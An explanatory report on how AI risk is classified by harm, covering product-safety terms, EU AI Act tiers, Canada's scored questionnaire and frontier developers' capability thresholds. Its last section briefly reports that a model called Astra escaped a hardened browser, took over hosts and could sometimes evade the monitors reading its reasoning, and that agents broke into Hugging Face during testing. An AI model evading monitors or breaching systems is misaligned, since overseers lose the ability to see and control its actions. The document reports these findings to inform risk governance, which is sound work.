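# How AI risk is classified by potential harm, and why the ratings are unreliable

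## What does it mean to classify AI by the harm it could do?

AI risk classification means sorting artificial intelligence into levels according to the harm it could do, and attaching duties or safeguards to each level. Governments do this through laws such as the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which bans a few uses of AI, sets heavy obligations for some others and leaves most alone. Companies that build the most capable models do it in their safety policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous abilities. Organisations that record AI accidents grade each one afterwards by how bad it was. The levels are usually called risk tiers, and the point at which something passes from one tier to the next is called a threshold.

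Much of the thinking behind classifying AI by potential harm, along with its basic vocabulary, comes from the much older field of product safety. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, describes the AI Act as essentially a product safety law that treats AI systems as goods that manufacturers must make safe.

### From hazard to harm

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the core terms in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. EU legislators adopted this definition of risk almost word for word, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows.

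The guide's definition of harm is too narrow for AI. It doesn't cover a person whom a bank's software wrongly turns down for a loan, because that person has no injury or damaged property. Under the AI Act, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards, defines harm even more broadly, to include economic loss and potentially the failure to receive a benefit. For AI, harm therefore has to mean damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment.

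For example, a shop that sells cleaning products might put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The hazard is the underlying language model's tendency to make up facts and state them with confidence, which exists whether or not anyone gets hurt. Exposure is how many customers the hazard can reach, and how often. If the chatbot assures a customer that two products are safe to mix when they give off a toxic gas, ISO/IEC call that a hazardous event. The customer may still avoid injury by reading the label. If the customer mixes the products and breathes the gas, the resulting lung injury is the harm.

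Likelihood therefore depends on the exposure, on how often the hazardous event occurs, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a month about mixing products, the chatbot answers 1 in 1,000 of them dangerously, and 9 in 10 of the customers who get a dangerous answer notice the warning on the label. Then:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 injury a month, on average

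A likelihood only means something for a stated event over a stated time. A chatbot's injury rate can be given per question, such as one in every 10,000, or per period of time. Both figures can be correct, so an assessor who leaves out the unit or the period can make the same hazard look either rare or routine. Risk also depends heavily on exposure. A chemical plant in a crowded city poses a greater risk than an identical plant in a desert, to adapt an example from *Name it to tame it*, a page by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Likewise, a flaw in a chatbot matters more when millions of people use it.

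Severity is a separate quantity, because counting questions does not show whether the gas might cause a cough or a death. Severity can also differ between groups of people. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI harms, gives each affected group its own severity value.

Now the shop adds a filter that catches 95% of the questions about mixing and passes them to a member of staff, who answers correctly. The average falls to one injury every 20 months. This is the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. The filter changes only the likelihood of injury, since a customer whose question gets past it still breathes the same gas. ISO/IEC ranks removing the hazard by design first, guards such as this filter second, and warnings to the user last, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions.

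*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and uses an example to distinguish them. The hazard is a language model's tendency to produce text biased against particular groups. Describing the risk also requires a severity and a likelihood. The severity here is "critical" because the resulting discrimination or incitement could injure several people.

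Confusing hazard with risk matters most for capable models. An ability to write code that breaks into computer networks is a hazard, and how much risk it carries depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims are defended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats such capabilities as hazards because they have both good and bad uses, though it says the line between hazards and other sources of risk is somewhat subjective. A risk rating based only on the capability measures just the hazard. One way to avoid this is to use a 1981 scheme by Kaplan and Garrick, described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which records every risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

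### Use, system, model, incident

The shop's chatbot gets a different risk rating depending on whether the rating covers a use, a whole system, a general-purpose model, or an incident that has already happened.

A use is a job that someone gives to AI. Judged by its use, the chatbot ranks near the bottom of the risk scale. *Risk levels*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists customer-service chatbots with spam filters and computer games among applications that face minimal rules or none. The main duty is to tell people they are talking to a machine. If an employer used the same software to choose between job applicants, without changing any code, the use would be hiring. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiring belongs to the AI Act's high-risk tier.

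A system is the finished product. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot, which developers build by adding content filters and a user interface to a general-purpose model. Canada's federal government rates AI at the system level. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, before a department automates a decision about people, it must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, on matters such as the data, the algorithm's logic, bias and what happens when a human has to step in. The score determines the system's level, from I to IV. Two systems that do the same job could receive different levels because one has better safeguards.

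In the EU, a system's tier depends largely on its intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose the shop bought its chatbot from a supplier that markets it as an assistant for any task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would treat such a system as high-risk unless the supplier's materials consistently limit its application or rule out high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. So the supplier's assistant can be high-risk while the shop's use of it is close to the lowest tier.

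The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks and that other companies may have built into hundreds of other products. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing, summarizes EU law as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones can carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission. The shop's chatbot may well run on a model of this kind, which would have the same rating even if it were used only for harmless tasks.

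Then a customer mixes the two products. Once an event has happened, its likelihood no longer needs estimating, only its severity. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, proposes three grades. An incident is an event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. It becomes a serious incident if, for example, someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health, and a disaster if it disrupts a community or society enough to strain its ability to cope. A night of coughing would be an incident, and a death would be a serious incident. One death would not prove that the regulator had put customer-service chatbots in the wrong tier, because low-risk activities occasionally kill people, but repeated deaths would be stronger evidence that it had.

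The OECD's use of "hazard" can confuse readers who know the older product-safety sense. Perset and Aranda use the word for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. If the customer reads the label just in time, the chatbot's bad answer is a hazard in their sense. In the product-safety sense, the answer is a hazardous event, and the hazard is the model's tendency to make things up.

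### What tiers are for

Classification means placing something in a tier, and assessment means gathering the evidence for that placement by finding the hazards and estimating how severe and how likely the harm is. Schemes divide this work differently. Canadian officials assess each system and use the score to set its level. Under the AI Act, legislators did much of the assessment in advance by listing high-risk uses, so a provider mainly has to check its product against the list. Mistakes can occur at either stage, since an assessor may misread the evidence about a system, or may read it correctly but have to apply a badly defined tier.

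Where to draw the lines between tiers depends on policy and social values as well as evidence. OPSS separates risk assessment from risk evaluation, in which officials combine the assessment's result with policy considerations such as public concern. ISO/IEC tie the tolerable level of risk to society's current values. Two countries could therefore agree on every fact about the shop's chatbot and still put it in different tiers without either being wrong.

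The main argument for tiers is that duties cost money, and tiers reserve the expensive ones for high-risk systems. In Canada, a Level I system needs only basic documentation. For Level IV, which covers decisions such as parole, Irigoyen and colleagues list external peer review, source-code transparency, plain-language explanations, a live human override and yearly re-certification. Tiers also help regulators decide where to focus, since none has the staff to inspect every spam filter.

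Companies that build advanced models can also use these classifications to decide on a response before they need it. Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take particular measures if a model meets a particular condition. Publishing such a promise makes it harder for a company to argue against a delay when the launch date is close and a competitor has just released a model.

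The drawback of tiers is that duties change abruptly at each threshold, while risk varies by degrees. Two systems of almost equal risk can therefore face very different duties if a threshold falls between them. A small assessment error may do no damage in the middle of a tier, but near the threshold it can remove a whole set of safeguards. The error that leaves people unprotected is underclassification, which means placing a system in a lower tier than its risk warrants.

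### Reliability and validity

If a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too low, a person who weighs 70 kilos will see 65 every time. The scale is reliable, because repeated measurements of the same thing agree, but it is not valid, because it doesn't show the person's actual weight. A scale that read 64, then 75, then 71 for the same person would be unreliable. Its average might be right, but any single reading could be off by several kilos.

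A risk rating can lack reliability or validity. It lacks reliability if ten assessors look at the same chatbot and place it in three different tiers, and statisticians can measure how much they disagree. If all ten choose the lowest tier but the chatbot injures customers every week, the rating is reliable but invalid. This kind of shared error is harder to notice because agreement is easily mistaken for accuracy. In ordinary speech "unreliable" covers both faults, so someone who calls AI risk ratings unreliable may mean either.

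Bengio and colleagues report doubts about both the validity and the reliability of the tests that feed into ratings. Companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do, when they decide whether to release models. The validity of benchmarks is hard to judge because of flaws in how people build and run them. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for weaknesses, raises doubts about reliability because results can change with the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack. Bengio and colleagues also use "reliability" to mean that an AI system does its job consistently. This differs from the reliability of the system's rating, since assessors can all agree about a system that often fails.

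Clearer definitions and better training can bring assessors' ratings closer together, but they don't correct an error that all the assessors share. To correct that, someone has to check the ratings against cases where the level of risk is already known. Such cases are scarce in AI, partly because many of the worst harms that the schemes address have not happened.

A hypothetical tool that ranks CVs for employers can serve as an example, since its error rate is given. It handles 2 million job applications a year and wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 1,000 because of a disability.

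## How do laws sort AI systems into tiers?

At that rate, the CV-ranking tool wrongly rejects about 2,000 applications a year. To find the tool's tier under the EU's AI Act, its supplier checks it against a series of legal definitions. Almost none of them depend on an error rate or on how many people the tool affects, so the supplier wouldn't need the 2,000 figure. Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire instead.

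### Scope and bans

The supplier first checks whether the tool is an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A tool that learned to rank applicants from past hiring data clearly qualifies. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, using a formula someone typed in, probably doesn't, even if its use leads to just as many rejections. The European Commission confirms that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the definition. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

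Article 5 bans nine practices by the European Commission's count, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

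Ranking CVs is not one of the nine banned practices, but adding a feature to the software could lead to a banned use. An employer that used it to infer its staff's emotions from the way they type would break the ban on emotion recognition, unless it had a medical or safety reason. Inferring emotions from what they write would probably be lawful under Article 5, because the European Commission treats typing rhythm as biometric data but not the content of a text.

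Some of the bans require an estimate of how likely harm is. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ninth ban depends partly on safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added it, prohibits companies from selling an image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without reasonable protections, even if the company never intended that use. Better filters can therefore make a banned image generator lawful, but better safeguards won't change the CV tool's tier.

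### Products under safety law

A system that Article 5 does not ban can still be high-risk under Article 6, in one of two ways. Under Article 6(1), the AI must be a product covered by one of the older product-safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale. Annex I covers toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and aircraft, among others. CV-ranking software is none of these, so Article 6(1) does not apply to it.

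For manufacturers who stay on this route, the section of the annex that lists their product determines how the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, makers of toys and medical devices, in Section A, must meet the requirements directly, while makers of cars, aircraft and trains, in Section B, are subject to them through their sector's own legislation. In July 2026 legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

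The hardest term on this route is "safety component". The European Commission's draft guidelines use the example of a household gas boiler with AI that adjusts combustion to save fuel. The manufacturer intends the AI to improve efficiency, not safety, but the Act's definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, or property. The AI is therefore a safety component if the boiler's design means that a fault in the AI could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that only learns when the household likes its heating on is not a safety component, because a fault would mean only a cold evening or a bigger bill.

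On that reading, the same software could be a safety component in one boiler but not in another. For example, it might not count as one if the boiler has a mechanical cut-off that shuts down the burner whatever the AI does. An assessor would have to study how the whole appliance fails, and would learn little about this from sales material.

Legislators found the definition of "safety component" too unclear and amended it in July 2026, after the Commission had published its draft. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance, convenience or user assistance is not a safety component. But under Article 6(1b), a system still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. Mayer Brown describes the change as narrowing the definition. The boiler's classification seems unchanged, because a failure could expose people to lethal carbon monoxide.

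The amended text is less clear about a fault that could damage only property, say by flooding a kitchen. The definition still mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so a manufacturer and a regulator could cite different provisions.

The amended text also doesn't give a minimum probability of failure. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility, which can be interpreted in many ways. A household may consider a fault theoretical if it has a one-in-a-million chance per boiler per year, but across 20 million boilers it would occur about 20 times a year.

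Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the independent check if it follows approved technical standards. In the Commission's view, the product stays in the high-risk tier even then. Since July 2026, however, a product no longer meets the independent-check condition if it needs the check solely because of radio interference or another risk unrelated to health and safety. An ordinary smart thermostat will therefore usually stay out of the high-risk tier.

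### Listed uses

The CV tool gets its tier from the other route, Article 6(2), which relies on a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it also matches one of the specific uses listed there.

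The list's employment category covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes a tool nearly identical to the hypothetical one. It compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters can override the ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The Commission mentions that such a tool could rank people with disabilities too low, as the hypothetical tool does, but a tool without that fault would be in the same tier.

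A supplier can't move a tool out of the high-risk tier by having a person make the final decision. The tier depends on what the tool is for, and human oversight doesn't change that. Oversight is already one of the duties that come with the high-risk tier.

The tier can depend on who uses the software. The list excludes a program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the results to nobody else, but it includes an employment agency's program that suggests vacancies to jobseekers, even if both use the same matching algorithm. The Commission reasons that the jobseeker controls the first program, while the agency's caseworkers may rely heavily on the second when they decide whom to refer to employers.

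An employer can also create a high-risk system without writing any code. An employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, despite clear instructions not to use it for hiring, changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's legal duties. If the original supplier had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system, it does not have to hand over its technical documentation, so the employer could be responsible for proving the safety of software it knows little about.

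### The exemption for listed systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system does only one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- finding patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
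- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The CV tool does none of these, since the Commission regards scoring and ranking as more than procedural work. It would also be high-risk under a separate rule, by which a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work, which is a fair description of what the CV tool does.

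The Commission would treat a cut-down version of the tool as exempt if it only copied information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The supplier could not get the full tool exempted by splitting it into separate modules for extracting the data, scoring it and sorting the scores. The Commission assesses such modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision.

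A small change in what a product does can move it from exempt to high-risk. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt. If it chooses the required skills itself, it is high-risk, because those skills affect who gets the job. Similarly, a program that checks an employer's past hiring for bias is exempt if it works on anonymised records of completed decisions. If it also evaluates individual recruiters, it is high-risk, because it is profiling them.

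Gasiola and colleagues read the exemption in Article 6(3) as requiring an assessment of the actual risk, with the four jobs as signs that the risk is low. The Commission treats the four jobs as the complete test. If Gasiola and colleagues are right, the maker of a water network safety system that profiles nobody could cite a long record of safe operation to argue that the system is exempt. On the Commission's reading, that record is irrelevant, and a system that does one of the four jobs is exempt even though some risk remains.

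Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, even though they benefit if it does. They must document their reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can demand the reasoning, overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties. The July 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but cut two items from the information providers must enter.

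### Transparency duties and the disputed fourth tier

Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026 interpret these terms broadly. Under the guidelines, a realistic scene of something that never happened can be a deepfake if it could have happened, and an AI agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for.

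A tool that only reads CVs and ranks them for recruiters has no transparency duties under Article 50. A supplier that adds a chatbot to interview applicants and score their answers must tell them that they are talking to a machine. It must also meet all the high-risk requirements, because the chatbot evaluates candidates. Both sets of duties can apply to the same system because the high-risk duties depend on what the system is for, while the transparency duties depend on whether it talks to people or generates content.

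This overlap is why some legal scholars reject the usual picture of the Act, the European Commission's pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. "Limited risk" corresponds to the transparency duties. Gasiola and colleagues leave that level out and count three, citing earlier legal work that denies it is a distinct level of risk. The structure of the Act supports them. Each system should fit on one level, but the interviewing chatbot would belong on two. The transparency duties also don't increase with the danger, so a chatbot that tells jokes needs the same notice as one that discusses medicines.

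The dispute matters in practice because a supplier who takes the pyramid literally might assume a chatbot is "limited risk" and never check the list of high-risk uses.

A system can also be high-risk by both routes, for instance if it is a medical device that ranks emergency calls. Under the July 2026 amendments, the provider of such a system follows the approval procedure in the product law.

### When the duties begin

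The CV tool is classified as high-risk, but its supplier has no high-risk duties yet. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. They did so because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The transparency duties mostly kept their start date of 2 August 2026, although generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

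Older systems may never face the high-risk duties. If the supplier puts the first copy of the CV tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers afterwards, and the duties begin only if it significantly changes the design. Two products could therefore rank the same applicants identically but come with different protections, depending on when each first went on sale. Providers and deployers of older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

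The Commission's guidance has been late too. The law required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, as the newsletter datalawgy (2026) noted in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The draft's examples could change in that version, and its chapter on products needs revision because it quotes the definition of "safety component" from before the July amendments. Even the final guidelines won't settle disputes such as the one over Article 6(3), because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

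### Why legislators used a list

When legislators put hiring in Annex III of the EU AI Act, they judged the whole category dangerous enough to regulate before assessing any particular product, and suppliers of hiring software have to accept that judgment.

The main advantage of a list is predictability. The CV tool's supplier can find the tool's tier by reading a few pages before spending money on development, and the answer is the same in all 27 member states. Neither the supplier nor the regulator has to estimate how often the tool will harm someone, which is hard before anyone has used it. A list also leaves less room for the company, which would bear the cost of a higher tier, to underestimate the risk.

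A list doesn't account for differences between individual systems. Suppose a small employer builds a tool with the same error rate as the larger tool but receives only 500 applications a year. It would wrongly reject one person every two years, compared with 2,000 people a year for the larger tool, yet both would be in the high-risk tier. Cutting the error rate to a tenth wouldn't change the tier either.

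The Act does consider the risk of the actual system, but only after classifying it as high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues note that the high-risk requirements scale with a system's purpose and the risk it poses, so the small employer could justify simpler risk management than the large supplier. This applies only to systems on the list. The provider of any other system has no duty to carry out such an assessment, however often the system goes wrong.

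Outsiders also can't easily check the legislators' judgment. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's later guidelines. They argue that the tiers reflect a balance between possible harm and the reasons for using a system. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but treats it as high-risk when an employer uses it for safety, even though it is just as intrusive. Two systems in different tiers may therefore be equally harmful to the people they affect.

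The Commission reviews the list in Annex III every year and can add a use by a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. A new use must fall in one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. This is hard to show because nobody has put the existing uses on a common scale.

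The CV tool is easy to classify using a list, because its supplier openly sells it for a purpose the law names. The boiler is much harder to classify, since its tier depends on what happens when the software fails.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian departments use a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. Each answer earns points, and areas with a higher maximum score carry more weight.

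| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The row for the decision shows the clearest contrast with the EU. Classification under Annex III depends mostly on the kind of decision a system supports, while Canada's assessment covers this in one question worth 8 of 169 points. Most of the points come from the data the system uses and its impact on people, including how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. The section on the project also covers effects on people with disabilities, so an honest assessment of a tool like the CV ranker should at least mention them.

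Staff add up the risk points to get a raw score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, they deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise they deduct nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. A score of up to 25% means Level I, for automation with hardly any impact. Level II, for moderate impact, covers scores above 25% and up to 50%, and Level III, for high impact, covers those above 50% and up to 75%. Any higher score means Level IV.

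Suppose a department assesses a tool of its own and gets a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points out of 77, just over the 80% mark, the department can take the deduction:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%

The tool drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points it would stay in Level III and face stricter requirements, although one point is unlikely to make much difference to anyone's safety. The deduction doesn't change the level of systems further from a threshold, such as one with a raw score of 110, which is Level III with or without it.

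Low-scoring systems don't need the deduction either. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps officers manage a workload of claims. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its safeguards earned no deduction, so its final score was also 30, which put it in Level I. At that level, the department didn't need peer review or human involvement in the decision. The assessment used an earlier version of the questionnaire, so its score can't be compared directly with a current one.

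A questionnaire fits an individual system better than a list does, but it depends on the people filling it in knowing the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no points for a protection it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it can understate the risk. The data questions alone carry up to 55 points, almost a third of the total, so a department that knows little about its data could place a system a whole level too low. Departments must redo the assessment before the system goes into use and publish the result, which gives them a chance to fill the gaps and outsiders a chance to notice them.

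## How do AI developers rate their most capable models?

The EU's list and Canada's questionnaire both start from what a system will be used for. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know this, because customers decide later. The model behind the CV-ranking tool may also run the shop's chatbot, write software and plan laboratory experiments, so a list of uses would put it in several tiers at once.

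The most dangerous uses are also ones that no provider would advertise, and a person who wants to build a weapon will ignore the intended purpose in the instructions. A model can also cause harm before it has customers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills.

Developers rate models by their abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with policies that set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. Developers run tests called capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached one of these capability thresholds.

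### What the policies cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, the third covers AI systems so heavily relied on that they could carry out catastrophic sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. They apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

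Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. They cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another area combines AI research with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

A model that excels at hacking could therefore reach OpenAI's top level without crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

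Of the three companies, only Google has a threshold for manipulation. According to AI News, it covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. None of these terms is defined numerically, so two assessors could read the same test results differently. Google DeepMind (2025) first runs early-warning tests, then a wider assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company reviews a detailed argument that it has made the risk manageable. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches that level.

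### Two thresholds reached in 2026

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
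- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took over the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

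This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published account describes one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI's staff had to judge that the results would apply to other systems.

The Critical rating delayed Astra's release until 3 September. OpenAI isolated its training systems, limited access to the most advanced hacking functions and added monitors that can halt the model. In tests with prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left the other safeguards to catch about 1 request in 12, and one of those safeguards has weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instruct it to try.

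Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because a trend can cross it as well as a model. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts it as met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Double means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient:

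Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale

Doubled year: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale

Anthropic reported on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation, which is based on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had rated its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true because the filing is about the direction of the company's research, while the earlier rating is about a single model.

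Expectations give earlier warning than test results, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders can't check unpublished forecasts, and Zinner notes that some of Anthropic's are not public. Even past acceleration is hard to determine. In August Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report.

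For this threshold, Anthropic plans safeguards that include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and public risk reports with outside review. Some further duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic did not name a model in its November announcement, so it is unclear whether those duties have begun. The company says it is still evaluating the implications.

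### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much more like the tiers in law. It paired each level of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped fixed levels for future models because Anthropic found that listing specific controls in advance was too rigid. Anthropic also argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their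 models won't make anyone, even a team backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

Some of the remaining commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If a competitor will soon have one, the promise no longer applies, even though Anthropic's model is just as dangerous. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

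OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes making structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any major training run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises safeguards by stage (research, use by staff, and release) and requires a model to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. The Critical level remains, but much of the new work concerns what a model might do inside the company before anyone decides to release it.

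In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside its existing critical levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

Unlike a list of controls, an argument can cover a threat that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. The advantage of a list is that an outsider can check whether a company has put each control in place. Whether an argument is strong enough is a matter of opinion. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

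Frequent changes to the thresholds also make ratings hard to compare over time. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define in measurable terms. The July version excludes cases where progress is steady or slowing. For example, if AI tools keep the rate of progress steady when it would otherwise have fallen by half, they have doubled it, but the threshold isn't met.

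### Biological weapons under three policies

All three companies set thresholds for help with biological weapons. The table compares them, using the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind.

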